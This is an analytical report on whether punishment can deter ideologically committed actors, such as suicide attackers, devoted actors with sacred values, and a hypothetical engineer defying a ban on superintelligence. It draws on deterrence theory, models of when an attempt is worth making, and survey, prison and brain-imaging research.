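# Deterring ideologically committed actors who accept punishment

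## What does deterrence require, and how does accepting punishment defeat it?

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by convincing them that it will bring them more harm than benefit. Freedman (2021), in *Introduction*, traces the idea to criminology, where the philosopher Jeremy Bentham assumed that criminals were rational and self-interested enough to weigh the pain of punishment against the profit of crime. Strategists developed the idea into a theory in the 1950s and 1960s, when the main threat was nuclear retaliation. After the attacks of September 2001, scholars and governments argued over whether deterrence was any use against terrorists.

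A threat deters people only if they would rather stay alive, free or solvent than carry out the act. But some bombers intend to die in the attack, and some protesters sit down in the road and wait for the police. In this report, a committed actor is a person or group that values a cause enough to accept prison, ruin or death to advance it.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in the US Congress to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning roughly AI that matches or outdoes people across a broad range of tasks, and to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules in place. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar (2026), *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for a person and the "corporate death penalty" for a company. The bill was unlikely to pass, as Cappelletti (2026) reported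 in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But suppose such a law were in force, and an engineer were convinced that finishing a forbidden system would end most disease and that each year of delay costs millions of lives. The engineer would dread twenty years in prison, but would consider it tiny compared with those stakes. Whether the threat works would depend less on the length of the sentence than on how likely the engineer thinks the project is to succeed.

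A law like this would be part of a collective restraint, an agreement or rule by which many parties hold back from developing a technology. The restraint has to be collective because a developer that stops alone lets its rivals take the lead. The AI company Anthropic gave this warning when it suggested a global pause in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026).

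Some philosophers have in mind a longer halt, called the "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then spend perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value before taking any irreversible step, such as settling other stars. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early statements of the idea. A single party could end this period early for everyone, and could do so out of conviction. A value-confident defector is someone who breaks a collective restraint in the firm belief that doing so is right or best for the world.

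### Punishment, denial and prevention

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), and most later writers use his distinction. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) adapts it to cover groups and individuals as well as states. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening later harm to something the actor values, while deterrence by denial makes the act look unlikely to succeed.

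For Trager and Zagorcheva, denial includes both guarding targets and convincing terrorists that the state will make no concessions under attack. "Success" therefore has to mean achieving the aim, not merely carrying out the act. A bomb can go off as planned while the campaign behind it fails, and a group that foresees this faces denial even if nobody guards the target.

Prevention differs from both. It means making an act impossible or interrupting it, whatever the actor decides, and it is what people mean when they say someone has to be "stopped". Snyder drew a similar contrast between deterrence, which works on the enemy's "intentions", and defence, which reduces the enemy's "capability" to do damage (quoted in Yamashita, *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*). Criminal lawyers call a similar idea incapacitation, which Weinblatt (2008), in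 *Why the Prevention of Terrorism Requires Extraordinary Solutions*, describes as precluding crime without appealing to the individual's calculations. Prison can also work this way, because an inmate cannot rob a bank from a cell, whether or not the sentence frightens others.

The same measure often serves several of these purposes. A guard at a laboratory door lowers an intruder's chance of success, can physically stop the intruder, and can make the arrest that leads to punishment. Snyder conceded that nobody could draw an absolutely sharp line between punishment and denial. To help separate denial from prevention, we can ask whether a measure would still work if the actor never learned of it, and whether it would still work if it were a bluff. A hidden alarm would work without the actor's knowledge, so it is pure prevention. A dummy camera might work as a bluff, and it is pure denial because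 its effect depends entirely on what the actor believes.

Cold War strategists mostly preferred denial to punishment, but their reason does not apply to committed actors. In a chapter of the volume that Freedman introduces, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation reports that most classic studies consider denial more reliable, because an aggressor can see troops in its path but may doubt that a threat of terrible retaliation will be carried out. Yamashita, following Snyder, likewise describes punishment as a heavy but improbable consequence and denial as a lighter but nearly certain one. Both arguments rest on doubts about whether the punishment will happen, but a committed actor may fully believe the threat, expect to receive the full sentence, and go ahead anyway.

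Trager and Zagorcheva list the conditions under which a threat of punishment works. The actor must understand the threat, and costs and benefits must sufficiently influence the actor's decision. The deterrer must be able to harm something the actor values, which usually requires finding the actor. Both the threat and the promise to leave the actor alone if they comply must be believable. Finally, the actor must value what is under threat more than the expected value of acting. A state with good police, honest courts and a clear statute can meet every other condition and still fail to meet this one, because it depends on how committed the actor is to the cause.

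### When an attempt is worth making

The economics of crime expresses that last requirement as a comparison of expected benefits. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Gary Becker (1974) treats an offence as a choice like any other. A person offends if the utility they expect from it exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. Becker explains why some people become criminals by differences in their benefits and costs, without a special theory of the criminal mind. Because he counts "psychic" income as well as money among the benefits, the theory can cover someone who acts for a cause.

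In Becker's equation the offender has the gain in either case, and conviction subtracts the punishment from it. An attack or a forbidden research project can fail outright, so the equation needs one further quantity, the chance of success. With that addition, and with the simplification that gains and losses just add up, an actor tries when

**q × B > p × S**

where q is the chance of success, B the value of success, p the chance of punishment and S its severity. *Deterrence theory*, an overview of the strategic literature, gives the same comparison from the defender's side: deterrence holds when the cost of the threat, times the chance that the deterrer carries it out, exceeds the benefit of the act times the chance that it succeeds.

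All four quantities are the actor's own estimates, so a threat can't deter someone who hasn't heard of it. S also has to be the additional loss the actor expects from being punished for acting. An actor who expects prison whatever they do has an S of zero, however long the legal sentence. This is why Trager and Zagorcheva insist that every deterrent threat contains an offer. Similarly, someone who expects to die in a catastrophe within ten years unless they act would lose ten years of life by being executed, rather than fifty.

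Punishment operates on the right-hand side of the condition, through p and S, while denial operates on q. Prevention is not in the condition, because the condition describes a decision and prevention works whatever the actor decides. Detection can affect either side, since catching an offender after the act raises p and catching conspirators beforehand reduces q. The difference matters a great deal for someone who does not mind prison. Weinblatt argues that a person ready to commit an act of terror is sensitive only to the risk of early capture, and concludes that states should spend on finding plots instead of lengthening sentences. The argument is theoretical and has no data behind it, but its logic is sound for anyone whose S is small relative to B.

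Dividing both sides by B gives the success threshold, the lowest chance of success at which an actor still finds the attempt worth making:

**q = pS / B**

Suppose B and S are measured in years of the actor's own life, and B is 1,000. This means the actor would give up 1,000 years of life for certain success if they had that many. The figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a real person. If the actor has about 50 years left, S cannot rise above 50, because the worst a court can ordinarily do is take all of them, by execution or by imprisonment until death. If punishment is certain, p is 1 and the threshold is at most 50/1,000, or 5%. Anyone who values the cause this highly and sees a better than 5% chance of success will make the attempt, even knowing they will be punished.

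At that point the state can add nothing more, because p cannot exceed 1 and the state cannot take more years than the actor has. Torture might count for more than the loss of a life, but even a penalty twice as bad as death would only move the threshold to 10%. Becker remarks that if deterrence were the only aim, a society could bring the probability of conviction close to 1, set punishments above the gain, and so reduce offences "almost at will". This requires a punishment that exceeds the gain, which is possible for a burglar, whose haul is worth a few years of liberty at most. If an actor values the gain at twenty lifetimes, no punishment of that person can exceed it.

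Catching offenders is expensive, and Becker shows that if offenders respond only to the product of p and S, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing those few more harshly. Once S has reached its limit, harsher punishment can no longer make up for a lower p, so any fall in p lowers the threshold proportionally. If the actor thinks there is an even chance of escaping, the threshold falls from 5% to 2.5%.

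Punishment can still deter a committed actor who thinks success is unlikely. If conviction is certain, the engineer's threshold is a 2% chance of success under a 20-year maximum sentence and 5% under a life sentence. The harsher law therefore deters an engineer who puts the chance of success at 3% or 4%. It makes no difference to one who puts it at 30%, because the expected gain is 300 years and the penalty is at most 50.

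Commitment also makes denial harder. The political scientist Robert Pape, whom Trager and Zagorcheva quote, described many terrorists as "not deterred by fear of punishment or of anything else". A willingness to die would explain why punishment doesn't deter them, but the prospect of failure still could, since a person who is ready to die for a result can be unwilling to die for nothing. Trager and Zagorcheva raise the objection that if motivation is high enough, even a small probability of success justifies an attempt. If a thief values the haul at 10 years of life and faces an expected penalty of 6, the threshold is 60%, and a decent lock may be enough to bring q below it. To deter the engineer, the defender has to bring the engineer's own estimate of q below one in twenty. Trager and Zagorcheva answer the objection in part by proposing threats to a group's political aims. Such a loss to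 the cause would add a separate term to the right-hand side, one that the length of a human life does not limit.

So far the actor has gone to prison whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Some successes remove the punisher. A coup that works leaves its leaders in charge of the courts, and Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly by its ability to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government, so that whoever built and controlled such a system might have little to fear from a prosecutor. In that case only failure brings punishment. The actor now tries when

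**q × B > (1 − q) × p × S**

where p has become the chance of punishment after a failure. Collecting the terms in q gives a threshold of pS/(B + pS). With the same numbers as before this is 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. Alexander George's formula for deterrence between states, which Yamashita reproduces, has the same shape, because in it the aggressor either suffers retaliation or keeps the benefit and never does both.

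The drop from 5% to 4.8% hardly matters, but the same change matters a great deal for people who care less about the cause, as the thresholds for different values of B show (with S fixed at 50 and p at 1).

| Value of success, in years of the actor's life | Threshold if punishment follows in any case | Threshold if success removes the punisher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none: never worth trying | 83% |
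| 50 | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A person in the top row, with an ordinary desire for money or fame, would never try if a life sentence were sure to follow. But if success would put them beyond the reach of the law, the same person would try at good odds. No finite punishment can then raise the threshold to 100%, because a plan certain to succeed carries no risk of punishment. Such an act tempts people who are not committed actors, and a threat that would otherwise deter them completely works only when the odds look poor. At the bottom of the table, the punisher's survival is irrelevant because the actor had already accepted the punishment.

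### Wanting punishment, using it and paying it

People who say that they accept punishment may mean quite different things, and the condition gives a different answer for each.

A martyr wants the punishment. Weinblatt points out that a suicide bomber inflicts on himself the heaviest penalty any court could impose, and generally believes that he will be rewarded in the afterlife. For such a person S is negative. If death as a martyr is worth 50 years to the bomber, the right-hand side of the condition is minus 50, so the attempt is worth making even with no chance of success, and the threat of execution becomes an inducement. Two details of the martyr's beliefs can change this. The reward may depend on dying in a particular way, in which case a bomber who survives and spends forty years in a cell is punished without being rewarded, and prison is a real threat to him even though execution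 is not. Or the reward may depend on the attack harming the enemy, in which case it belongs on the left-hand side, multiplied by q, and denial can reduce its expected value.

The civil disobedient openly breaks a law to change it or another policy, submits to arrest, and uses the punishment as part of the message. Prison is still unpleasant, so S is positive. But being seen to suffer it may win support, so punishment raises q as well as p × S. If success is again worth 1,000 years and the sentence is one year, the protester gains more than they lose when publicity from the trial raises the cause's chance of success by more than a tenth of a percentage point. For a 20-year sentence, the break-even point is two percentage points. The protester also needs p to be high and the punishment to be public, because a penalty that nobody hears about is just as unpleasant but persuades no one. Quietly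 dropping the charges may therefore frustrate such a person more than seeking the maximum sentence.

Another kind of actor would much prefer to avoid prison, which benefits neither them nor their cause, but will accept it to achieve their goal. Weinblatt considers an extreme version, a "risk-ignorant" terrorist who gives punishment no weight, so that any probability multiplied by any sentence comes to zero. The more usual actor is surely someone like the engineer with the forbidden project, who minds punishment but values the goal more. Such a person will work in secret if they can, choose the method that is hardest to trace and wait for a better moment, all of which a martyr or a civil disobedient has less reason to do. This secrecy lowers p and makes the actor harder to find in time to stop.

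## Do people with sacred values weigh costs and rewards?

The success threshold assumes that committed actors weigh the years they could lose against the value and likelihood of success. For some values, people may not do this. A sacred value is one that its holder won't trade for any amount of money or other material benefit. It need not be religious. National sovereignty and the right to own a gun can both be sacred in this sense.

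The refusal could have several explanations, and deterrence would work differently under each. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance" (quoted in Econlib's *Tetlock the Prophet*). If B is literally infinite, the threshold pS/B is zero, and the actor would give up only if success became impossible, whatever the punishment. Someone who follows a rule, such as "we do not sell holy land", may never consider the consequences of refusing, in which case neither the penalty nor the odds affect the decision. Or the person may be willing to accept a large enough offer, which nobody has made yet.

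### Devoted actors

The anthropologist Scott Atran explains extreme sacrifice through the "devoted actor", someone who holds sacred values and feels at one with the group that shares them. To measure this feeling, called identity fusion, researchers ask people to drag a small circle for "Me" towards a large circle for the group, to the position that best shows their relationship with it. Those who put themselves at the very centre of the large circle count as fused.

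*What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) describes surveys in which the people most willing to make sacrifices were "devoted actors", who hold a value sacred and are fused with a group that shares it. In two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of jihadist recruitment, about a third of the residents sampled held strict Islamic law sacred and were fused with a family-like group of comrades. Only these residents were more willing than not to make costly sacrifices for that law, including fighting and dying. In Taiwan in 2025, 49% of 613 reservists, first responders and others likely to deal with an invasion were devoted actors on behalf of democracy. In Spain the figure reached 12% only after researchers reminded people of terrorist threats. If a third of a neighbourhood can be devoted actors, most of them presumably never attack anyone, so the category includes far more people than a government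 needs to deter.

Other psychologists doubt that sacred values do much to explain willingness to fight and die for a cause. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2021) reports six online surveys of 1,272 people, mostly Americans, about gun rights or abortion. The surveys measured how far people refused to trade their position away (sacred values), how strongly they saw it as a matter of right and wrong (moral conviction), and how far they agreed with statements such as "I am one with my position on gun control" (fusion). They also asked how willing people were to fight and die for the cause. When all three measures were analysed together, fusion was the strongest predictor in every survey, although in one it narrowly missed statistical significance. Sacred values improved the prediction in only one survey, and moral conviction in only a different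 one. Fusion and sacred values also did not reinforce each other, although Atran's framework implies they should.

Martel and colleagues suggest that sacred values may matter more in conflicts between groups, which their surveys did not emphasise, and that their questions about fusion may simply have been better. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "I would never trade this for money" as a sign that someone would go to prison for it. Many people surveyed refused to trade their position but were not especially ready to suffer for it. Readiness to suffer was more closely associated with treating the cause as part of oneself.

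### Offers that made opposition worse

The best-known evidence that people do not weigh costs and rewards when sacred values are at stake comes from field experiments by Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), they surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

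Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer, but only some were absolutists, who ruled out a trade no matter how much their people would gain. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up part of the "Land of Israel". Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes inside Israel. More than 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

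The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The "taboo" version required a painful compromise in return for peace. The second added a material incentive, and the third left out the incentive but had the other side give up something it held sacred. Each population answered questions about two sets of such deals.

| Respondents | Taboo deal | Added incentive | Symbolic concession |
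|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return and there are two states | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
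| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem and there are two states | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The incentive made non-absolutists less angry about the deal and less supportive of violence against it, as an economist would expect. But absolutists were angrier and more supportive of violence when the deal included the incentive than when it didn't. This happened in every experiment with the settlers and the students, and absolutist refugees reacted the same way. The incentive was money in some versions and a life of peace and prosperity, free of the fear of violence, in others.

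The result is hard to fit into the condition for making an attempt. Let R be a reward for holding back. An actor who goes ahead loses it, so it should discourage them just as a penalty would, and they should try only when

**q × B > p × S + R**

If B stays the same, raising R can only make the attempt less attractive. The absolutists' reaction therefore means either that they were not making this comparison or that the offer raised B, because they took it as an insult and now had their honour to defend as well as their land. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct. Either way, a government that used the formula to calculate a bribe would make things worse.

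*Psychology out of the Laboratory* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2011) lists similar results from later studies of students at Islamic schools in Indonesia, Muslims and Hindus in India over disputed holy or national sites, and Iranians who considered their country's nuclear energy programme sacred. It also describes a 2005 survey that asked Palestinians whether a dead attacker's family could properly request compensation of 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. The more the family requested, the less acceptable people found it.

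### Concessions with no material value

The symbolic concessions had almost no material effect. In the settlers' deal, for example, Israel would take in no refugees anyway, so a Palestinian renunciation of the right of return would change little in practice. Yet absolutists in all three populations were less angry about a deal that included such a concession than about the taboo deal alone. Settlers and refugees also showed less support for violence, although Ginges and colleagues do not report the same for students.

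They report some of these effects as changes in odds, the share of people who react in a certain way divided by the share who do not. An Israeli concession multiplied by 0.518 the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and by 0.519 the odds that an absolutist refugee would report "joy" at hearing of a suicide attack. A Palestinian concession multiplied by 0.25 the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers. If a fifth of a group would otherwise react in one of these ways, a multiplier of about 0.52 would reduce that share to 11%, and a multiplier of 0.25 would reduce it to 6%.

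Ginges and colleagues think the symbolic concession worked by reducing the humiliation of those who had to compromise. Better prospects of peace do not seem to explain the change, since respondents did not think a deal with such a concession was more likely to succeed. The researchers report that Ariel Sharon, the Israeli prime minister who removed the settlers from Gaza, told Atran he realised too late that he should have called them heroes making another sacrifice for Zionism.

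At least in a survey, absolutists respond to what an offer implies about them and their cause. This is also relevant to governments' conciliatory policies.

### Does everyone have a price?

In *Thinking the unthinkable*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2003) reports that people react with outrage to trading a sacred value for a secular one, but often go along with it once someone presents it as a routine decision or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. He sees many such values as only "pseudo-sacred". People say they would never compromise, and perhaps believe it, but they find a way to compromise when the consequences of refusing become extreme. Leigh Thompson, quoted in Gibson's *Making Sense of the Sacred*, goes further and argues that truly sacred values cannot exist, because with enough compensation everyone "has their price".

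Baron and Leshner (2000) found that many people who said something should never be allowed softened their position when asked to imagine cases in which it might be acceptable. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* reports that they described such values as "strong opinions, weakly held". But *Tetlock and Taboo* reports that 60% of people still opposed markets in organs and babies when Tetlock asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers or a high guaranteed income, or that every other method had failed.

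Atran replies that the pseudo-sacred argument rests on what American students say about hypothetical trades, whereas people in real conflicts do fight, die and sacrifice their families. That is a fair reply to the claim that all sacred values are a pose, but it doesn't show that the respondents in Israel and Palestine would have refused any sum, because nobody offered them a very large one. The offers were large enough to move non-absolutists, but a thousand dollars a year for ten years would not change most families' lives, and a billion dollars a year is modest when divided among a whole country. People who are insulted by one offer might be tempted by a much larger one, and the experiments don't rule this out.

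Atran's interviews also contain a case that fits Tetlock's account. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, became angry at the idea of American aid in return for giving up the right of return, saying "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." He called an Israeli apology important "as a beginning", but not enough, because people had lost houses and land. He and other Hamas leaders indicated that they could keep the right of return as a principle and accept less in practice if Israel apologised, took back a token number of refugees and paid victims compensation in the form of *diya*, the traditional "blood payment". Atran concedes that they may have been posturing. If they meant it, the right of return had real but limited weight for them, and what they would accept depended on whether the other side described the money as payment for giving up that right or as redress for what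 people had lost.

Deterrence depends partly on what people would lose by holding to a sacred value. Most legal penalties take the offender's own money, freedom or comfort, and people find it most offensive to trade a sacred value for things of this kind. Tetlock's work implies that they give way more easily when holding firm would sacrifice something else they hold sacred, such as other people's lives.

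### From rewards to threats

Ginges and colleagues did not threaten anyone in any of their experiments. They varied rewards and recorded what people said about imaginary deals. Some of their measures of violence were even further from behaviour, because respondents predicted how much support violent opposition would have among their own people.

In their 2011 review, Ginges and colleagues extend the result to punishment. They argue that if commitment to sacred values motivates terrorists to a significant extent, economic penalties and physical punishment are likely to fail too, unless combined with appeals to what the terrorists hope for. The formula supports this extension because it makes no distinction between losing a reward and suffering a penalty. But people who don't follow the formula for rewards may not follow it for penalties either, and there is a psychological reason to expect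 them to respond differently to the two. People who take a bribe sell what they hold sacred, which makes them traitors in their own eyes. Someone who backs down to avoid prison can keep the value and tell themselves that they had no choice. A person could therefore be furious at a bribe and still give in to a threat.

The most direct evidence on penalties comes from Iran. Atran reports that international sanctions increased support for the nuclear programme among some Iranians, mostly rural and religious supporters of the government, who saw it as a sacred mission. This real penalty seems to have strengthened their commitment, but it fell on the whole country. People who supported the programme in a survey risked no extra punishment, so they had less to lose personally than someone deciding whether to commit a crime.

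Ginges and colleagues also report a survey that asked settlers about their own violence. Settlers who thought violence was effective were no more likely than others to have taken part in it or to intend to. These answers are closer to behaviour than reactions to a hypothetical deal are, although they rely on what people admitted in an anonymous questionnaire. The result is also evidence of rule-following rather than an infinite B, because people who multiplied a huge B by their chance of success would act more readily when they thought violence worked.

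Atran generalises from two decades of such work that "cost imposition", the attempt to deter attacks by making the enemy lose too much from them, is "unlikely to dissuade devoted actors", and he criticises American military doctrine for relying on it. His strongest support comes from the war against Islamic State in Iraq, where his team interviewed combatants near the front. Asked to rate the physical strength of each side, fighters from Islamic State and the Kurdish group PKK threw down their tablets and declared that only spiritual strength mattered. These two groups contained more devoted actors than the regular army or the militias. The researchers checked the fighters' claims against their casualties and time at the front, so the evidence includes behaviour under severe threat. Martel and colleagues mention a similar finding from Libya in 2011, where militiamen who were fused with their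 battalion were more likely to have volunteered for the front line than for support work.

Atran's conclusion is convincing for people like these. It is less secure as a claim about everyone who meets his definition of a devoted actor, because people deterred by the danger would have stayed away from the front and the researchers would never have met them. He also says that the framework is not meant to model leaders' strategic decisions about whether and when to send devoted actors into danger.

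### Commitment in prison

A prison study came closer to measuring reactions to punishment. In *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members*, Gómez, Atran and colleagues (2022) interviewed 350 men in 35 Spanish prisons and analysed the answers of 277. Of these, 57 were jihadists, including returned Islamic State fighters and men involved in the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The others were 79 members of Latino gangs, 94 Muslims whose crimes were unrelated to jihad, and 47 members of local criminal bands.

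The researchers wanted to know what the men would sacrifice for their main value, which they took to be religion for the Muslims and honour for the gangs and bands. In a pilot study, questions about dying and killing made some prisoners uneasy, so the final survey used five smaller losses as a proxy. It asked whether a man would give up his prison income, contact with his family, enjoyable activities or his comforts in prison, or accept a transfer to a prison further from his family. The team also dropped its usual test for sacred values, because jihadists were insulted by the suggestion that they might compromise their religion for material benefits.

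Jihadists were more willing than any other group to make these sacrifices for their value. After an average of 39 months in confinement, they felt as fused with their religion as they remembered feeling at sentencing. Gang members reported that their attachment to their gang and its honour had fallen sharply. Prison seems to have weakened the gang members' commitment but not the jihadists', although the comparison depends on the men's memories of how they used to feel.

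A prison governor could impose any of the five losses, so the answers are more relevant to punishment than reactions to a peace deal are. But nobody imposed them in the study. Every man in it was also a prisoner who had broken the law despite the threat of prison, so the sample excludes people with the same beliefs who obeyed the law because they were afraid of being caught.

Gómez and colleagues also looked for factors associated with less willingness to sacrifice. Men who felt closer to Spain, its security forces and the prison staff were less willing. Men who believed that the state had sentenced them out of vengeance, or to humiliate and harm them, were more willing. Closeness to family was indirectly associated with less willingness, because men who felt closer to their families perceived less discrimination and, in turn, less injustice in their sentences. If these links are causal,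 the way a state treats a prisoner can matter as well as the length of his sentence. But the team measured everything in one session, and a man who is already losing his commitment may get on better with the guards as a result.

The study also cites reoffending rates in Spain of 7% for a broad sample of jihadists and 45% for gang members. The jihadists kept their beliefs for longer, yet men like them were much less likely to reoffend. Surveillance, rehabilitation, age or fear of another sentence could each explain the difference, and the figures do not separate their effects. Given these rates, it is risky to predict that a man will act on his beliefs again because his commitment has not weakened.

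### Brain scans and the influence of other people

If people follow a rule instead of weighing consequences, their brains might show less of the activity associated with weighing them. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, tested this on Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, the al-Qaeda associate behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. From 146 men, they selected 45 who endorsed violence and said they would personally advocate or use it. Thirty agreed to take part, and 29 were included in the scan analysis after technical problems excluded one. In the scanner, each man rated his willingness to fight and die for six values he held sacred and six he did not.

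The average rating was 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for the others, and the men answered faster when the value was sacred. They also showed less activity for sacred values in several regions that earlier research had linked to weighing costs and consequences, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how emotional, familiar and prominent each value was to the men.

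These results fit the rule-following explanation only loosely. The same brain region can take part in many mental processes, so low activity there does not prove that someone has stopped calculating. Niazi (2026), in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, warns against such inferences in general, and adds that findings from men selected for extreme views should not be generalised to other people. There was no comparison group of non-radicals, and the men faced no real choice or penalty. They may also have weighed the costs and decided years earlier, in which case they would answer quickly without calculating again. A new threat could then make them reconsider.

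A second experiment in the same study did reduce the men's willingness to fight and die. The researchers showed each man what they said was the average rating in Barcelona's Pakistani community, and for some values they set it two points below his own. The men then lowered their own ratings, for sacred values as well as for the others. When the team contacted 18 of them six months later, what they held sacred had hardly changed. A person can thus become less willing to fight for a value without giving it up, and deterrence requires only that. In this case the influence came from people whose opinion mattered to the men, without any threats.

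Other people can also make someone more willing to fight for a value. Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, recruited 38 young men from Barcelona's Moroccan community who had said they would take part in or assist jihadist violence. Half played an online ball game in which the other players, who had Spanish names, threw them the ball only twice in 30 throws. These men became more willing to fight and die for values they had not considered sacred, and their brain activity for those values became more like their activity for sacred ones. Prison excludes people far more harshly than a two-minute game, so punishment might increase the number of causes someone is willing to suffer for.

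## Are suicide attackers beyond the reach of threats?

After September 2001, many officials and scholars concluded that deterrence could do little against terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva quote several of them. The White House's 2002 National Security Strategy said that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy", and a RAND study called deterrence too limiting and too naive for a war on terrorism.

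The claim that threats cannot deter suicide attackers rests on three arguments. The first is that terrorists are irrational, so they do not weigh costs against benefits. The second is that they are willing to die, so no penalty frightens them. The third is that they have no "return address", meaning that a state cannot retaliate against people it cannot find.

Irrationality is the weakest of the three arguments that terrorists can't be deterred. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that terrorist groups usually rank their goals, choose methods that serve those goals and, when useful, work with groups whose beliefs they reject. They also quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1979 that deterrence requires "much less than full rationality".

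The other two grounds describe the bomber well, but a bomber seldom works alone. *Making Palestinian "Martyrdom Operations"/"Suicide Attacks"* (Merari, Fighel and colleagues, 2009) reports that only a few of the 2,937 suicide bombers between 1981 and 2008 acted entirely alone. Behind the rest were leaders, recruiters, bomb-makers and funders, most of whom expected to survive the attack. A state can look for such people, and they have something to lose.

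### Organisations that choose suicide attacks

Robert Pape argued in *Dying to Win* (2005) that organisations adopt suicide attacks because they have seen such attacks win concessions. In his account, groups use them in campaigns to coerce democracies, above all to drive foreign forces out of land the groups consider their own. Webber, Klein and colleagues (2015), in *Divergent paths to martyrdom and significance among suicide attackers*, cite an estimate that suicide attacks make up 4% of terrorist attacks but cause 32% of the deaths.

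Pape's data, however, stop at the end of 2003, as Crenshaw notes in *Explaining Suicide Terrorism*. Pape had counted 315 attacks by then. The psychologist Ariel Merari counted 2,622 by the end of 2008, so most of the attacks in that period came after the ones Pape studied. Other researchers have proposed different purposes, such as wrecking a new democracy or showing more commitment than rival groups. The purpose matters for deterrence because a government can discourage a group that wants concessions by refusing to make any, but this will not discourage a group competing for the admiration of its own public.

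On all of these accounts the organisation is calculating, and it also seems to be when it chooses whom to send. In *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (2007), the economists Benmelech and Berrebi studied Palestinian bombers during the second intifada, the uprising that began in 2000, and found that organisations sent older and better-educated bombers against more important targets, where these bombers were more likely to succeed and killed more people. This makes sense if able bombers are scarce, since the organisation can use each one only once. In Webber and colleagues' international sample, more educated attackers also killed somewhat more people, although older ones did not. Some of the effect may come from the bombers' own competence, because the organisers whom Merari and colleagues interviewed almost always chose the city but often left the exact spot to the bomber.

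Those interviews covered 14 regional organisers from Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and Fatah, who had prepared 52 successful or attempted suicide attacks between them. Nine said they would not carry out such an attack themselves. "I am willing to fight but not to die in a suicide attack," one said. The other five said they were willing in principle but had more important work to do.

The organisers therefore accepted a risk of death but not the certainty of it, and for them S, the severity of the punishment, was above zero. They would still not be easy to deter, because all of them said they would carry on even if their families suffered for it, and four mentioned that their family homes had already been demolished. Whom a state threatens also matters. All five Hamas organisers and four of the five from Islamic Jihad said they would suspend attacks if their political leaders ordered it,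 but three of the four from Fatah said they would not. A threat that persuaded Hamas's leaders could stop many cells at once, while a state would have to persuade Fatah's cells one at a time.

### Dying for a cause, or for other people

The most familiar explanation of suicide bombers is commitment to a cause. *Do Suicide Terrorists Have Personality Problems?* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2010) summarises what parents told Merari when he interviewed the families of 36 Palestinian bombers. Twenty-seven of the 36 had been active in Hamas or Islamic Jihad, 15 had lost friends in the struggle, and 18 had spent time in Israeli jails. Jail had not deterred those 18, but the interviews covered only bombers' families, so they do not show how many other people gave up militancy after prison.

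Some recruits were much less committed. Merari and colleagues also interviewed 15 would-be bombers who had survived. Eight had volunteered, and recruiters had approached the other seven. One of the seven, whom they call Majed, was 18 and preparing to study abroad when a Hamas commander he knew slightly asked him to carry out an attack. He disliked the idea but "did not know how to say no", so he agreed and hoped to leave the country first. Within weeks the commander had written a will for him and filmed him reading it. Majed survived only because he was arrested the next day.

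Another man, Salah, refused at first because he did not want to die. His recruiter took him for a walk every evening, arranged meetings with senior members and offered his family $25,000. Salah eventually agreed after reading verses on martyrdom by himself in a mosque. *Ordinary People and Death Work* (2006), another interview study, likewise found that perpetrators were not always willing, and that some used an attack to escape a personal problem they could have solved in a less lethal way.

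Majed placed little value on success. He agreed because refusing would have embarrassed him. His agreement does not show that he valued the cause above his life, although anyone who saw only the video would have inferred that he did.

### The wish to matter

Webber and colleagues think that the motives people usually list, including revenge, glory, shame and money for the family, all involve a quest for significance, the desire to matter in the eyes of one's group. A humiliation or bereavement can set off this quest (significance loss), and so can the chance to become a hero (significance gain).

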